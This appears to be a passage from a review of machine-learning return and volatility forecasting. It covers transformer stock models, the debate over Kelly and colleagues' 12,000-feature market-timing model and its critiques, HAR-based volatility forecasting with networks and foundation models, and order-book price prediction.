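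The full transformer repeats a nonlinear version of this step ten times and has about one million weights. Kelly and colleagues used 132 characteristics, retrained the model every month on the previous 60 months, and averaged the results from ten random starts. They compared it with simpler models, including a network with a single, extremely wide hidden layer from *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* (Didisheim, Malamud and colleagues, 2023). The table gives annual Sharpe ratios before costs. The factor model in the first row uses only a handful of well-known return patterns and was the best of four such models.

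| Model | 1968–2022 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factor model | 1.80 | 0.97 |
| Linear model, 132 characteristics | 3.60 | 2.03 |
| One very wide hidden layer | 3.91 | 2.42 |
| Linear model with links between stocks | 3.89 | 2.25 |
| Deep network without links | 4.31 | 3.07 |
| Transformer | 4.57 | 3.37 |

The deep network without links has the same design as the transformer but treats each stock separately, so the gap of 0.26 between them measures what the links add. The transformer still had a statistically significant alpha after adjustment for all the other models in the comparison. Depth also mattered, since the transformer's Sharpe ratio with one block instead of ten was 3.8, below that of the deep network without links.

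This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that extra layers did not help. One likely reason for the difference is that a transformer keeps its full width from block to block, and each block adds to its input instead of replacing it. The extra depth therefore doesn't squeeze the data into two numbers.

Kelly and colleagues also trained each model separately on companies of different sizes. The transformer's ratio was 4.42 for the smallest group but only 1.84 for the largest, which contains companies bigger than 80% of those on the New York Stock Exchange. The models trained on all stocks performed much like those trained only on the smallest group, so the ratio of 4.57 mostly reflects companies in which large investors would struggle to trade. But the transformer's advantage over other models was greatest among the largest companies, where the other machine-learning models had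 ratios between 1.05 and 1.18.

The test also benefits from hindsight, since it begins in 1968, decades before researchers published many of the 132 characteristics.

### Other countries, larger companies and later years

Researchers selected most of these predictors because they had worked in the United States, so stocks elsewhere provide a partly independent test. *Predicting Stock Returns With Machine Learning* (Witter, 2025) reviews several studies of this kind. In Europe, Drobetz and Otto found that machine learning beat linear models and that neural networks were among the best methods. In emerging markets, Hanauer and Kalsbach found higher returns with trees and networks than with linear models.

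Leippold and colleagues found that returns were more predictable in China than in the US, especially for small companies and those not owned by the state. In China, ease of trading and volatility predicted returns better than valuation ratios did, which the researchers linked to the large role of individual investors. Cakici and colleagues studied 46 markets and also found higher returns from smaller companies, but profits were higher in developed markets than in emerging ones.

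Witter's own work supports using as much data as possible. He trained a three-layer network on 212 predictors for all US stocks and compared it with ten networks each trained on one sector, such as energy or health care. From 1994 to 2022, the network trained on all stocks had a size-weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.07, compared with 1.14 for the sector networks, which lost more from having fewer examples than they gained from specialising. Even simple regressions for each sector earned more than the sector networks, but only in the first half of the test, when training data were scarcest.

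Results for large companies over longer horizons are much weaker. CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting* describes another study by Cakici and colleagues, from 2023, which used eight models to forecast returns from 153 characteristics of US companies. The researchers trained the models on seven years of data, validated them on the next three and tested them on the year after that, then moved this window forward through data from 1972 to 2020. Long-short portfolios of the top and bottom fifths of stocks, weighted by size, had annual alphas of 10.2% to 19.2% with monthly forecasts and 4.1% to 9.8% with annual ones. For annual forecasts of large companies in 2001–2020, every model had a negative alpha, between −3.7% and −0.4%.

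These portfolios may still have made money, because the alphas are measured against six well-known factors, such as momentum and company size. Gu and colleagues reported an annual R² of up to 4.91% for the 1,000 largest stocks, but this may contain little information about which large stocks to buy, since a constant forecast of 7.2% a year would score about 4% on stocks with an annual volatility of 35%.

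Performance has also weakened over time. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the returns of all the models flattened around 2002, and all did worse in 2017–2022 than before. In *All Sizzle, No Steak!* (May 2026), Janisch and colleagues retested elastic nets and neural networks from well-known earlier studies on other samples and on data extended to 2023. According to CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction*, they found that the gains were smaller in recent years, especially after 2020, and that most came from small stocks that are hard to trade. Company characteristics provided most of the predictive power, and economic data added much less.

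With only three years of data after 2020, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.58, which is too large to tell whether the signals have disappeared or just performed poorly by chance. The decline after 2002 is better supported because it rests on two decades of returns.

Replications can also disagree because they use different settings, such as the size of a network or the strength of its penalties. In *Overhyped?*, a large study of US stocks, Timmermann reports that some choices virtually guarantee good forecasts while others guarantee poor ones, and that there is little agreement on which values to try. A replication may therefore fall short of the original result because its own settings were poor or because the original's were lucky.

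### The network or the predictors?

Gu and colleagues attribute their networks' success to interactions between predictors, but later models also had many more predictors than traditional ones. The table from Kelly and colleagues allows a rough separation of these two effects. Over the whole test period, moving from the best simple factor model to a linear model with 132 characteristics raised the Sharpe ratio by 1.80. Replacing the linear model with a deep network added 0.71, and including links between stocks added another 0.26. After 2002, the wider set of predictors and the deep network contributed about equally, at 1.06 and 1.04.

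In *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, Esakia and Goltz (2025) ran a more direct test. They gave ridge regression and a three-layer network either a few well-known predictors or the 94 characteristics from Gu and colleagues' study. In a conventional backtest, both the network and the extra predictors raised returns significantly, and the network with all 94 characteristics earned 3.63% a month.

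They then excluded very small companies, added each predictor only once researchers had published it, and subtracted trading costs. The monthly return from the network with many predictors fell to 0.79%. With few predictors, ridge regression lost 0.07% and the network earned 0.14%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving the network the wider set of predictors added 0.65 percentage points a month, about three times as much as replacing ridge regression with a network when predictors were few. With the wider set, the network's advantage over ridge regression was significant only at the 10% level. For portfolios without short selling, the gains from more complex models were even smaller and not significant.

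## Timing the market with more parameters than data

Simple models have a poor record at forecasting the stock market as a whole. In 2008 Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested predictors that economists had proposed, such as interest rates, inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices. Most had little predictive power on unseen data. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, report that a 2024 update reached much the same conclusion. They add that linear forecasts became worse after 1974, probably because many predictors had worked only in the periods when researchers discovered them.

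Campbell and Thompson replied in 2008 that simple economic constraints improve such forecasts. They recommended never forecasting a negative excess return for the market, and argued that even a tiny R² can be valuable.

That debate was about models with a few parameters. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) argued that such models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that analysts should use the largest model they can compute. The *Journal of Finance* published it in 2024. At least six papers had challenged it by August 2025, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025).

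### From 15 predictors to 12,000

The largest model in the study works as follows:

1. Start with 15 predictors, consisting of 14 from Welch and Goyal's data and last month's market return.
2. Draw 15 random weights, multiply each predictor by its weight, add up the results and double the sum. Record the sine and cosine of that number as two new "features".
3. Repeat this with new random weights until there are 12,000 features.
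4. Fit a ridge regression of the next month's return on the features, using only the latest 12 months.
5. Take a position in the market proportional to the forecast. A month later, move the 12-month window forward and fit the regression again.

For example, two predictors equal to 0.5 and −1, with random weights of 0.8 and 0.3, have a weighted sum of 0.1. Doubling this gives 0.2, and the two features are its sine and cosine, 0.199 and 0.980.

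The model is a neural network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights going into the hidden layer keep their random starting values, and training fits only the weights coming out of it. Kelly and colleagues chose this design because it let them vary the number of features from one to 12,000 without giving the model any new information. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the performance figures.

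The number z sets how strongly ridge regression penalizes large weights. In the "ridgeless" version, z is so close to zero that the penalty matters only when several sets of weights fit the data equally well. The regression then picks the set with the smallest weights overall.

### Why the error can fall again

With 12 features and 12 months, normally only one set of weights fits every training return exactly. These weights can be enormous, which makes the forecasts extreme. With more features, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the smallest of them can be quite modest.

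For example, suppose there is only one training month, in which the return was 6% and the model's single feature was 0.1. A perfect fit needs a weight of 60%, so if the feature rises to 1, the model forecasts a return of 60%. If the model has a second feature, which was 1 in the training month, the smallest weights that fit are 0.6% and 5.9%. If both features are 1 next month, the forecast is then 6.5%.

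Statisticians call this pattern double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then soars as the number of features approaches the number of observations, and then falls again. Guo and colleagues give a formula for the second fall in an idealised case, where the features are uncorrelated and contain no information about returns:

extra error = noise variance / (c − 1), where c = features / months

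The extra error is ten times the noise variance when c is 1.1, equal to it when c is 2, and only 0.1% of it when c is 1,000. A drop in error as the model grows is therefore no evidence that it has found a signal, since the drop may come entirely from the shrinking of this extra error.

Kelly and colleagues' theorem covers trading profits as well as forecast errors. Their investor doesn't know the true relationship between predictors and returns, so a small model leaves out part of it. Adding features raises her expected return because the model can represent more of the relationship. The volatility of her strategy peaks when the number of features is about equal to the number of months of data, then falls. With suitable shrinkage, her Sharpe ratio keeps rising as the model grows.

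The theorem assumes that total predictability is fixed and that each feature has the same expected share of it, according to Kelly's (2025) slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*. The proof also describes a limit in which the numbers of features and months both grow indefinitely at a constant ratio, and a regression on 12 months is far from that limit.

### The results on US stocks

On US market returns from 1926 to 2020, the results largely matched the theory. Volatility rose sharply near 12 features and then fell, while average returns rose with the number of features. Kelly puts the annual Sharpe ratio of the large models at about 0.4, with a *t*-statistic of 2.9 for alpha relative to holding the market. He also reports that Sharpe ratios rise with model size for international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

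A Sharpe ratio of 0.4 is lower than the market's, which Guo and colleagues put at 0.51 for 1931–2020. The strategy is useful only when combined with a market holding. Discussion slides from the Jacobs Levy Center (2022) put the strategy's information ratio at 0.25 to 0.3. An investor who combined the strategy and the market in the best proportions would have had a Sharpe ratio of √(0.51² + 0.30²), or about 0.59, before costs.

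(The 2022 version of the study mentions an improvement of roughly 0.47 a year, with a *t*-statistic near 3. Over some 90 years, a *t*-statistic of 3 corresponds to an information ratio of only about 0.32, so the lower figures are more plausible.)

Most of the models had an R² well below zero. Kelly and colleagues consider R² the wrong measure, since forecasts that are merely too large can still be useful for timing the market. The strategy's positions also looked sensible. It almost never bet on a fall, even without Campbell and Thompson's restriction, and it reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

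### A weighted average of 12 returns

A model is unlikely to learn all this from 12 months of data, because most of the predictors change slowly and vary little within a year. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model doesn't learn it.

His argument begins with algebra. When a ridgeless regression has more features than months, its forecast is always a weighted average of the training returns, although the weights need not add up to 1. The weights depend on how similar the current predictors are to those of each training month, and the returns themselves have no influence on them. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is close to:

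similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors)

Identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different months are near 0.

Suppose there are only two training months. Neighbouring months have a similarity of 0.7, and months two apart have a similarity of 0.5. After correcting for the overlap between the two training months, the regression gives these weights:

latest return: (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.69

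earlier return: (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02

If the market fell 2% in the earlier month and rose 3% in the latest one, the forecast is 0.69 × 3% − 0.02 × 2%, or about 2.0%. The model predicts that the latest move will continue, even though the market has just reversed direction. Its weights are the same whatever the returns.

If the predictors are more volatile, so that the similarities fall to 0.3 and 0.1, the weights become 0.30 and 0.01 and the forecast drops to 0.9%. The model has cut its position by more than half without any evidence that volatility lowers returns.

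The result is a momentum strategy that trades less in volatile times. In the actual 12-month model, the latest return has the largest weight on average, and earlier returns have smaller ones. The strategy also shrinks its positions whenever the predictors become volatile, which offers a mechanical explanation for its retreat before recessions.

Nagel then built a simple rule without any regression. It weights the past 12 returns in proportion to 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. The rule's information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features. When he controlled for the simple rule, the large model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its *t*-statistic was only 0.95.

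The 0.26 is slightly below the original figure because Nagel forecast ordinary returns, while Kelly and colleagues forecast returns divided by the market's recent volatility. These scaled returns are a little predictable even if the average return never changes, because dividing the same average by a lower volatility gives a larger number. When Nagel scaled returns the same way, he reproduced their result exactly.

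He also ran two experiments to test whether the model learns from its data:

- He added an artificial component to market returns that made gains tend to precede losses. The model kept betting on momentum, and its information ratio fell to −0.19.
- He randomly switched the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroyed much of the information in the predictors but preserved their persistence and volatility. The information ratio barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.23.

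The experiment with sign switches is the more convincing of the two. The artificial returns were very noisy, and the loss on them was not statistically significant at the 5% level. No method could reliably detect a weak reversal pattern in 12 observations, so the model's failure is unsurprising. But a method that found no pattern should have roughly broken even, and the algebra shows why this one tended to lose.

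Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reject these conclusions, arguing that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or evidence. When one of their tests replaced the predictors with equally persistent artificial series, the model did not reproduce its success. Nagel answers that those series had constant volatility, so they lacked the feature, kept in his own test, that makes the strategy trade less in volatile times.

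They also object that Nagel designed his momentum rule after seeing how the large model behaved, so it was not a benchmark that investors already had. This is a fair objection to the rule's information ratio of 0.39, which benefits from hindsight, but it doesn't affect the algebra or the finding that the model did nearly as well with scrambled predictors.

### The missing intercept

A regression normally includes an intercept, a constant that lets the average forecast match the average return. Kelly and colleagues left it out. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud defend this choice by saying that the market's average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. But the regressions used returns divided by recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16, with a *t*-statistic of 5.

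The features can partly make up for the missing intercept. Slow-moving predictors hardly change in 12 months, so a feature might stay close to 0.98 throughout. A positive weight on it raises every forecast by nearly the same amount, as an intercept would. Centring the features, by subtracting each one's average over the training months, prevents this.

Guo and colleagues compared the original model with versions that centre the features and versions that also include an intercept. Their benchmark is the average return over the same 12 training months. The table shows results for 1931–2020. The last column gives the *t*-statistic of alpha, controlling for the market and the strategy based on the 12-month average.

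| Forecast | Sharpe ratio | *t* of alpha against the market | *t* after also allowing for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold the market | 0.51 | – | – |
| Average of the past 12 months | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| Original model, ridgeless | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| Original model, z = 1,000 | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Centred, no intercept, ridgeless | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Centred, no intercept, z = 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
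| With intercept, ridgeless | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| With intercept, z = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| With intercept, z chosen from past data | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

Centring alone removes most of the model's apparent skill. Adding an intercept restores it, but the forecasts then closely follow the 12-month average and have a squared error about 1% higher than that average does. The 12,000 features therefore add little or nothing to the average.

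Guo and colleagues found further support for this by replacing each 12-month block of features with one from a randomly chosen date, which broke any link between predictors and returns. Over 100 repetitions, the mean Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real data.

The case is less complete for the original model. Its *t*-statistics after allowing for the average, 1.88 and 1.81, are just short of the usual threshold, and its returns had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.5 with those of the average strategy. Something else contributed to its performance, plausibly the volatility timing that Nagel describes. The two critiques are otherwise similar, because buying more after a good year is a form of momentum trading. The complaint about hindsight also doesn't apply to the 12-month average, since forecasters have long used averages of past returns as a benchmark.

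### When 12,000 features act as one parameter

Counting features is a poor way to measure the complexity of such a model. A better measure is its effective degrees of freedom, which describe how strongly the fitted values respond to the training returns. In an ordinary regression they equal the number of parameters. For ridge regression with an intercept, the formula is:

effective degrees of freedom = 1 + Σ d / (d + z)

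The 1 is for the intercept. Each d measures how much the features vary in one independent direction, and z is the penalty. Twelve months of centred data can vary in at most 11 directions, so the total can't exceed 12, even with 12,000 features and no penalty.

If each feature has a variance of 1, the values of d add up to about 12,000, or roughly 1,090 each if the variation is evenly spread. A penalty of 1,000 then leaves about 6.7 effective degrees of freedom:

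1 + 11 × 1,090 / (1,090 + 1,000) = 6.7

With a penalty of one billion, the sum is almost zero and only the intercept remains. The forecast is the average of the training returns, although the program still calculates 12,000 weights. A regression on the 15 original predictors, with no penalty and plenty of data, has 16 effective degrees of freedom, so it is far more complex in practice than the model with 12,000 weights.

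Guo and colleagues used past data to choose the penalty each month, by fitting the model to 11 months and checking its forecast for the twelfth. This procedure selected the largest penalty available, one billion, in 48% of cases, and the median effective degrees of freedom were 2.5. Choosing a penalty from one month's error is very noisy, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no sign that forecasting these data required a complex model.

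Kelly and Malamud themselves distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity and discuss the limits to what a model can learn. The two sides therefore seem to agree that a model with 12,000 features need not have learned 12,000 things, but they disagree about whether the large model's advantage in the market data came from learning.

### Averaging the scores or the forecasts

Another problem, which Jonathan Berk pointed out in 2023, is that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over the 1,000 sets of random weights, so they don't describe a portfolio that anyone could have held. Daniel Buncic showed in 2025 why this averaging matters when comparing small and large models.

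Suppose two draws produce strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 each, the same volatility and uncorrelated returns. The average Sharpe ratio is 0.2, but an investor who puts half her money in each strategy gets 0.28. Small models gain most from averaging across draws because their forecasts vary a lot from draw to draw. With 12,000 features, Nagel found almost no difference between draws, so averaging hardly changes the result.

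When Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) reports that adding a constant reversed the pattern, and small models achieved much higher Sharpe ratios than those published for the large ones.

Kelly and Malamud reply that the average of many small models is itself a large model, since a thousand models with ten features each use 10,000 features between them. They call the benefit of such averaging "the virtue of ensemble complexity" and present it as a new result. The argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for one enormous regression, and it doesn't answer the objection that the forecasts contain little beyond past returns.

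### How much 12 months can teach

Even if a complex relationship between predictors and returns exists, 12 observations reveal very little of it. Nagel calculated the Sharpe ratio that a ridgeless regression could achieve if the true relationship involved thousands of features and the researcher knew all of them. He took the noise level from the calibration of Kelly and colleagues, in which an investor who knew the relationship perfectly would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.3.

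| Features | Sharpe ratio with realistic noise | Sharpe ratio with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.06 | about 0.30 |
| 12,000 | 0.017 | 0.10 |

The published results were around 0.3 to 0.4. The model could reach that range by learning from 12 months of data only if returns contained no unforeseeable news. This is a strong argument that most of the measured performance came from something other than learning, although it assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that predictability is spread evenly among them.

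Other critics reached similar conclusions. As Nagel recounts, Hasan Fallahgoul derived limits on learning that rule out learning complex relationships from samples of this size, and Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that errors in the predictors reduce the benefit of adding features.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives a minimum penalty below which a random-feature model never has a smaller squared error than a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. Above that minimum, the model has the smaller error if the penalty is large enough, and weaker signals require larger penalties. If the true effects are spread evenly over all possible patterns, no penalty is enough. The signal must also be stronger when the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training.

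These results count against the ridgeless version but support large models with a heavy penalty. Laguerre used his minimum penalty to forecast the market and reports substantial gains over a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. That strategy may be easy to beat, because in the early decades of the data the market tended to continue in the direction of the past year. The 12-month average would be a harder test.

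### The theorem and the market evidence

None of these critiques refutes the theorem. Nagel says that large models with suitable shrinkage will often do better than small ones that leave out relevant predictors. The theorem shows that adding features can help under its assumptions, but not that the gain is large enough to notice in a short sample. With pure noise, a large model can at best shrink until it matches the historical average.

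Testing whether more training data improves a model's performance is one way to distinguish learning from coincidence. In a related model that ranks individual stocks, Didisheim and colleagues found higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12, which Nagel accepts as a sign of learning. The market-timing model, however, did better with 12 months than with longer windows. This could be because the market was changing rapidly, or because the model was acting as a momentum rule that works best with recent returns.

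Independent researchers have reproduced the alpha in the historical data, but nearly all the gains came before 1980. For 1975–2020, Guo and colleagues found Sharpe ratios of 0.33 to 0.39 for the two original versions in the table, against 0.56 for the market, and neither version had a significant alpha. Coqueret and Laguerre found large differences between 15-year periods, with average monthly strategy returns of 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. These returns are not adjusted for risk or position size, so the recent figure is not evidence of a revival.

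Forty-six years is also too short a period to establish whether the strategy has alpha. A strategy with a true information ratio of 0.3 would have an expected *t*-statistic of about 2 over that period, and so only an even chance of passing the usual significance test. The lack of alpha since 1975 is therefore weaker evidence against the model than its success with scrambled and misdated predictors.

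## Forecasting volatility and very short-term price moves

It is much easier to forecast how much a price will vary over the next day or week, or which way it will move over the next few seconds, than to forecast monthly returns. Neither kind of forecast is easy to profit from, which helps to explain why volatility and very short-term price moves remain predictable.

Volatility is predictable because it comes in clusters. Pollok (2022), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, quotes Benoit Mandelbrot's remark from 1963 that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". Traders cannot tell from a forecast of turbulence tomorrow which way the price will go, so they have little reason to buy or sell the share today, and their trading does not remove the pattern.

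Investors can bet on volatility through options, which are worth more when prices are likely to swing widely. If traders foresee high volatility and bid up options, buying them becomes less profitable, but the share price remains volatile. Pollok forecast the volatility of all S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2019 with several methods, though not neural networks. Clearly beating the standard models was hard, but small improvements in accuracy still led to economically significant gains in simulated option portfolios.

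### Realised volatility and the HAR model

Nobody observes volatility directly, so researchers estimate it from prices within the day. Realised variance is the sum of squared returns over short intervals, usually five minutes. A US trading day has 78 of them:

realised variance = r₁² + r₂² + … + r₇₈²

Realised volatility is the square root of realised variance, which is the sum of the squared returns within a trading day. If each of the 78 five-minute returns in a US trading day were 0.18% in size, the realised variance would be 0.00025 and the volatility 1.6% a day, or about 25% a year, which is typical of a US share. Shorter intervals would give more observations but also pick up the bounce between buyers' and sellers' prices. The measure leaves out overnight price changes.

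The standard benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It is a linear regression on three averages of past volatility or variance:

forecast = b₀ + b₁ × latest day + b₂ × average of 5 days + b₃ × average of 22 days

Suppose volatility was 2% on the latest day and averaged 1.5% over the week and 1% over the month. With illustrative weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.2 and a constant of 0.1%, the HAR forecast is about 1.5%. After a shock, volatility usually declines slowly over weeks, and the three averages approximate this decline with only four parameters. A common variant, Log-HAR, uses the logarithm of volatility to reduce the influence of extreme days.

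*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) tested Log-HAR on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. On average, Log-HAR's forecasts explained 52% of the variation in volatility one trading day ahead, 29% at five days and 6% at 22 days. By comparison, Gu and colleagues' best network had an R² of 0.40% on monthly stock returns. Brini's percentages slightly overstate accuracy because they come from regressions of outcomes on forecasts, which ignore errors in the forecasts' average level and scale.

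Squared error is a poor yardstick for volatility because a few extreme days dominate it. Many researchers prefer a measure called QLIKE:

QLIKE = (actual variance / forecast) − log(actual variance / forecast) − 1

QLIKE penalises underestimates of variance more heavily than overestimates. A perfect forecast scores zero, a forecast of half the actual variance scores 0.31, and a forecast of double the actual variance scores 0.19.

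### Neural networks against HAR

Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, forecast the next day's variance for 29 large US companies. They used data from 2001–2017 and reserved the last 847 days for testing. They first gave every model the three HAR averages, then added nine predictors, including the volatility implied by option prices and the dates of earnings announcements. The table shows average squared error relative to the basic HAR model.

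| Model | Three HAR inputs | Nine more predictors |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Log-HAR | 0.995 | 0.901 |
| Elastic net | 0.999 | 0.916 |
| Random forest | 1.020 | 0.901 |
| Best network | 0.954 | 0.885 |
| Worst network | 0.990 | 0.944 |

With the same inputs, the networks' errors were 1% to 5% lower than HAR's. Adding predictors helped more, but it also helped simpler methods. A linear regression in logarithms came within 2% of the best network, which Christensen and colleagues could identify only after the test. They trained the networks once but kept refitting the HAR models, which put the networks at some disadvantage. They found larger gains from machine learning at weekly and monthly horizons, which they attribute to forecasts that change more slowly.

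Whether a neural network forecasts volatility better than the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model depends on how carefully researchers fit the HAR model. *HARd to Beat* (2024) reports that on 1,445 US stocks, HAR remained a robust competitor to machine learning when researchers chose the training window length and refitting frequency well. A network may therefore beat a badly fitted HAR model without having found any new pattern in the data.

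Volatility also spreads between companies, and HAR does not account for this. *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?* (Wade, 2026) tested graph neural networks, which combine each stock's inputs with the average inputs of related stocks. The models forecast weekly volatility for 465 S&P 500 companies, with training data from 2015–2022 and test data from 2024–2025. The squared error was 0.0329 for HAR, 0.0324 for an LSTM and 0.0298 for the best graph network, 9% below HAR.

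That network linked stocks whose returns had moved together over the past 63 days, and it also received market-wide data such as credit spreads. Wade didn't give those data to HAR or the LSTM, so the links between stocks may explain only part of the gain. Without market-wide data, the graph networks scored between 0.0320 and 0.0337. The 63-day window also mattered, since the same design with a 126-day window scored 0.0321, hardly better than the LSTM.

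Directional accuracy is almost useless as a measure of skill in forecasting weekly volatility. HAR correctly predicted whether volatility would rise or fall in 71% of cases, compared with the 52% typical of return forecasts. But if weekly volatility were pure noise around a fixed level, always forecasting that level would get the direction right 75% of the time, because an unusually high week is usually followed by a lower one.

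Of Wade's models, one was the most accurate, another ranked the stocks best, and a third produced the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. With only two years of test data, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.7, so the third model's lead could easily be due to luck. The sample also has survivorship bias.

### Pretrained models

Time series foundation models did poorly on daily returns in the tests by Rahimikia and colleagues. Volatility should suit them better because, like the electricity and traffic data in their pretraining, it is persistent and tends to return to an average level. Brini compared nine of these models, with no further training on volatility, to eight econometric models. The table shows QLIKE relative to Log-HAR for some of them, averaged over the 50 assets.

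| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Six of the nine models never beat Log-HAR. Only Tiny Time Mixers beat it at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6%, and it was the smallest model, with fewer than a million weights. Some of the models may have been pretrained on data from the test period, but Brini doubts that memorisation explains the result, since Tiny Time Mixers had the least capacity to memorise.

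Even this small advantage came largely from the average level of the forecasts. All the models tended to underestimate variance, which QLIKE penalises heavily. After Brini corrected the average level of every model's forecasts, Tiny Time Mixers no longer beat Log-HAR at one or five days, though it still had the lowest error at 22 days. The ranking also depends on the error measure. By squared error, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt beat Log-HAR at every horizon.

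Brini also estimated what the advantage is worth to an investor who adjusts her holding each day to keep its volatility at 20% a year. Under his assumptions, perfect forecasts would be worth 4% of her wealth a year. Switching from Log-HAR to Tiny Time Mixers would gain her a few basis points, before trading costs. A simple average of the two forecasts was about as accurate as the better one, so she would not need to know in advance which would be more accurate.

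### Do networks learn more than linear structure?

Simulated data can help answer this because the researcher knows the true pattern. Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, simulated daily returns with clustered volatility, in which each return depended on the previous return and the previous shock. He trained networks on about four years of data and tested them on a fifth year. A simple recurrent network had an error of 0.253, against 0.307 for an LSTM and 0.310 for a gated recurrent unit, a simplified LSTM. The errors of both gated networks were correlated from day to day, so they had missed part of a purely linear pattern.

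Berger's simulated returns had no nonlinear patterns, so the experiment can't show whether networks find them. The linear pattern was also far stronger than in real markets, because the simulation carried 80% of each return into the next day. The experiment mainly shows that a more elaborate network can fail to learn even what a small regression would capture.

Berger's results on real S&P 500 returns are harder to believe. For 2022, the simple network had an error of 1.41%, while the standard deviation of returns was 1.51%. This implies a daily R² of about 13%, far above any credible value. Berger chose among many configurations partly by their test error, which probably explains some of the apparent accuracy.

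The study by Christensen and colleagues offers better evidence of nonlinear structure in volatility. With the same inputs, their best network had an error about 4% lower than Log-HAR's, so there seems to be some nonlinear structure, but not much.

### Equal errors, different portfolios

The choice between models can matter even when they are almost equally accurate. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Iannone and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the volatility of S&P 500 stocks with four kinds of network, each trained with three optimisers, the rules that convert errors into changes in the weights: stochastic gradient descent and the newer Adam and Muon. HAR had the lowest normalised squared error, at 0.567, while the networks ranged from 0.575 to 0.591.

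Cortesi and colleagues then compared pairs of networks trained with the same initial weights and data order but different optimisers. The two networks' typical errors differed in size by less than 0.7%, but their forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of a typical error. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser altered the forecasts more than retraining with the same optimiser did.

These differences affect how much an investor has to trade. Each day, Cortesi and colleagues sorted stocks into fifths by forecast volatility. From May 2020 to December 2024, the test period, the portfolios of the most volatile fifth chosen by two feedforward networks had almost identical Sharpe ratios before costs, 0.850 and 0.849. The network trained with Muon replaced 10.7% of its portfolio a day, and the one trained with gradient descent replaced 16.5%. If each purchase and each sale costs 5 basis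 points, the extra trading costs about 1.5% a year.

No optimiser consistently led to less trading, so an investor has to measure turnover for each model. In March 2026 Cortesi and colleagues reported a nearly threefold difference in turnover, but in their October revision the difference is no more than 58%.

### Order books and the next few seconds

The direction of a price also becomes predictable over seconds. An exchange's order book lists the open offers to buy and sell a share, with their prices and quantities. Suppose the best offer to buy is for 900 shares at $50.00 and the best offer to sell is for 100 shares at $50.02. The midpoint, $50.01, is the usual measure of the price. A buyer needs to take only 100 shares to use up the cheapest offer, so the midpoint is more likely to rise than to fall. Large investors also split their orders into many small ones, so buying or selling pressure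 tends to persist.

DeepLOB, a network that Zhang, Zohren and Roberts published in 2019, takes as input the last 100 updates of the order book. Each update contains 40 numbers, which are the ten best prices on each side and the quantities at those prices. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring prices and quantities, an LSTM tracks how they change, and the network outputs the probabilities that the price will rise, fall or stay about the same. Zhang and colleagues trained it on London stocks and found that it also worked on stocks outside the training data.

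In *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (2019), Sirignano and Cont trained LSTMs on the order books of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks to predict the direction of the next price change. A single network trained on many stocks predicted better than separate networks for each stock, even for stocks left out of its training data. This suggests that supply and demand move prices in much the same way across stocks.

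High accuracy can partly reflect how researchers define a rise. One definition in the DeepLOB study compares the average midpoint over the next few updates with the average over the last few. If the price has just risen, it is already above its recent average, so the label will probably be "up" even without a further rise. On a random walk, a forecaster who knows only whether the price is above or below its recent average gets the sign of the difference between the two averages right about 75% of the time.

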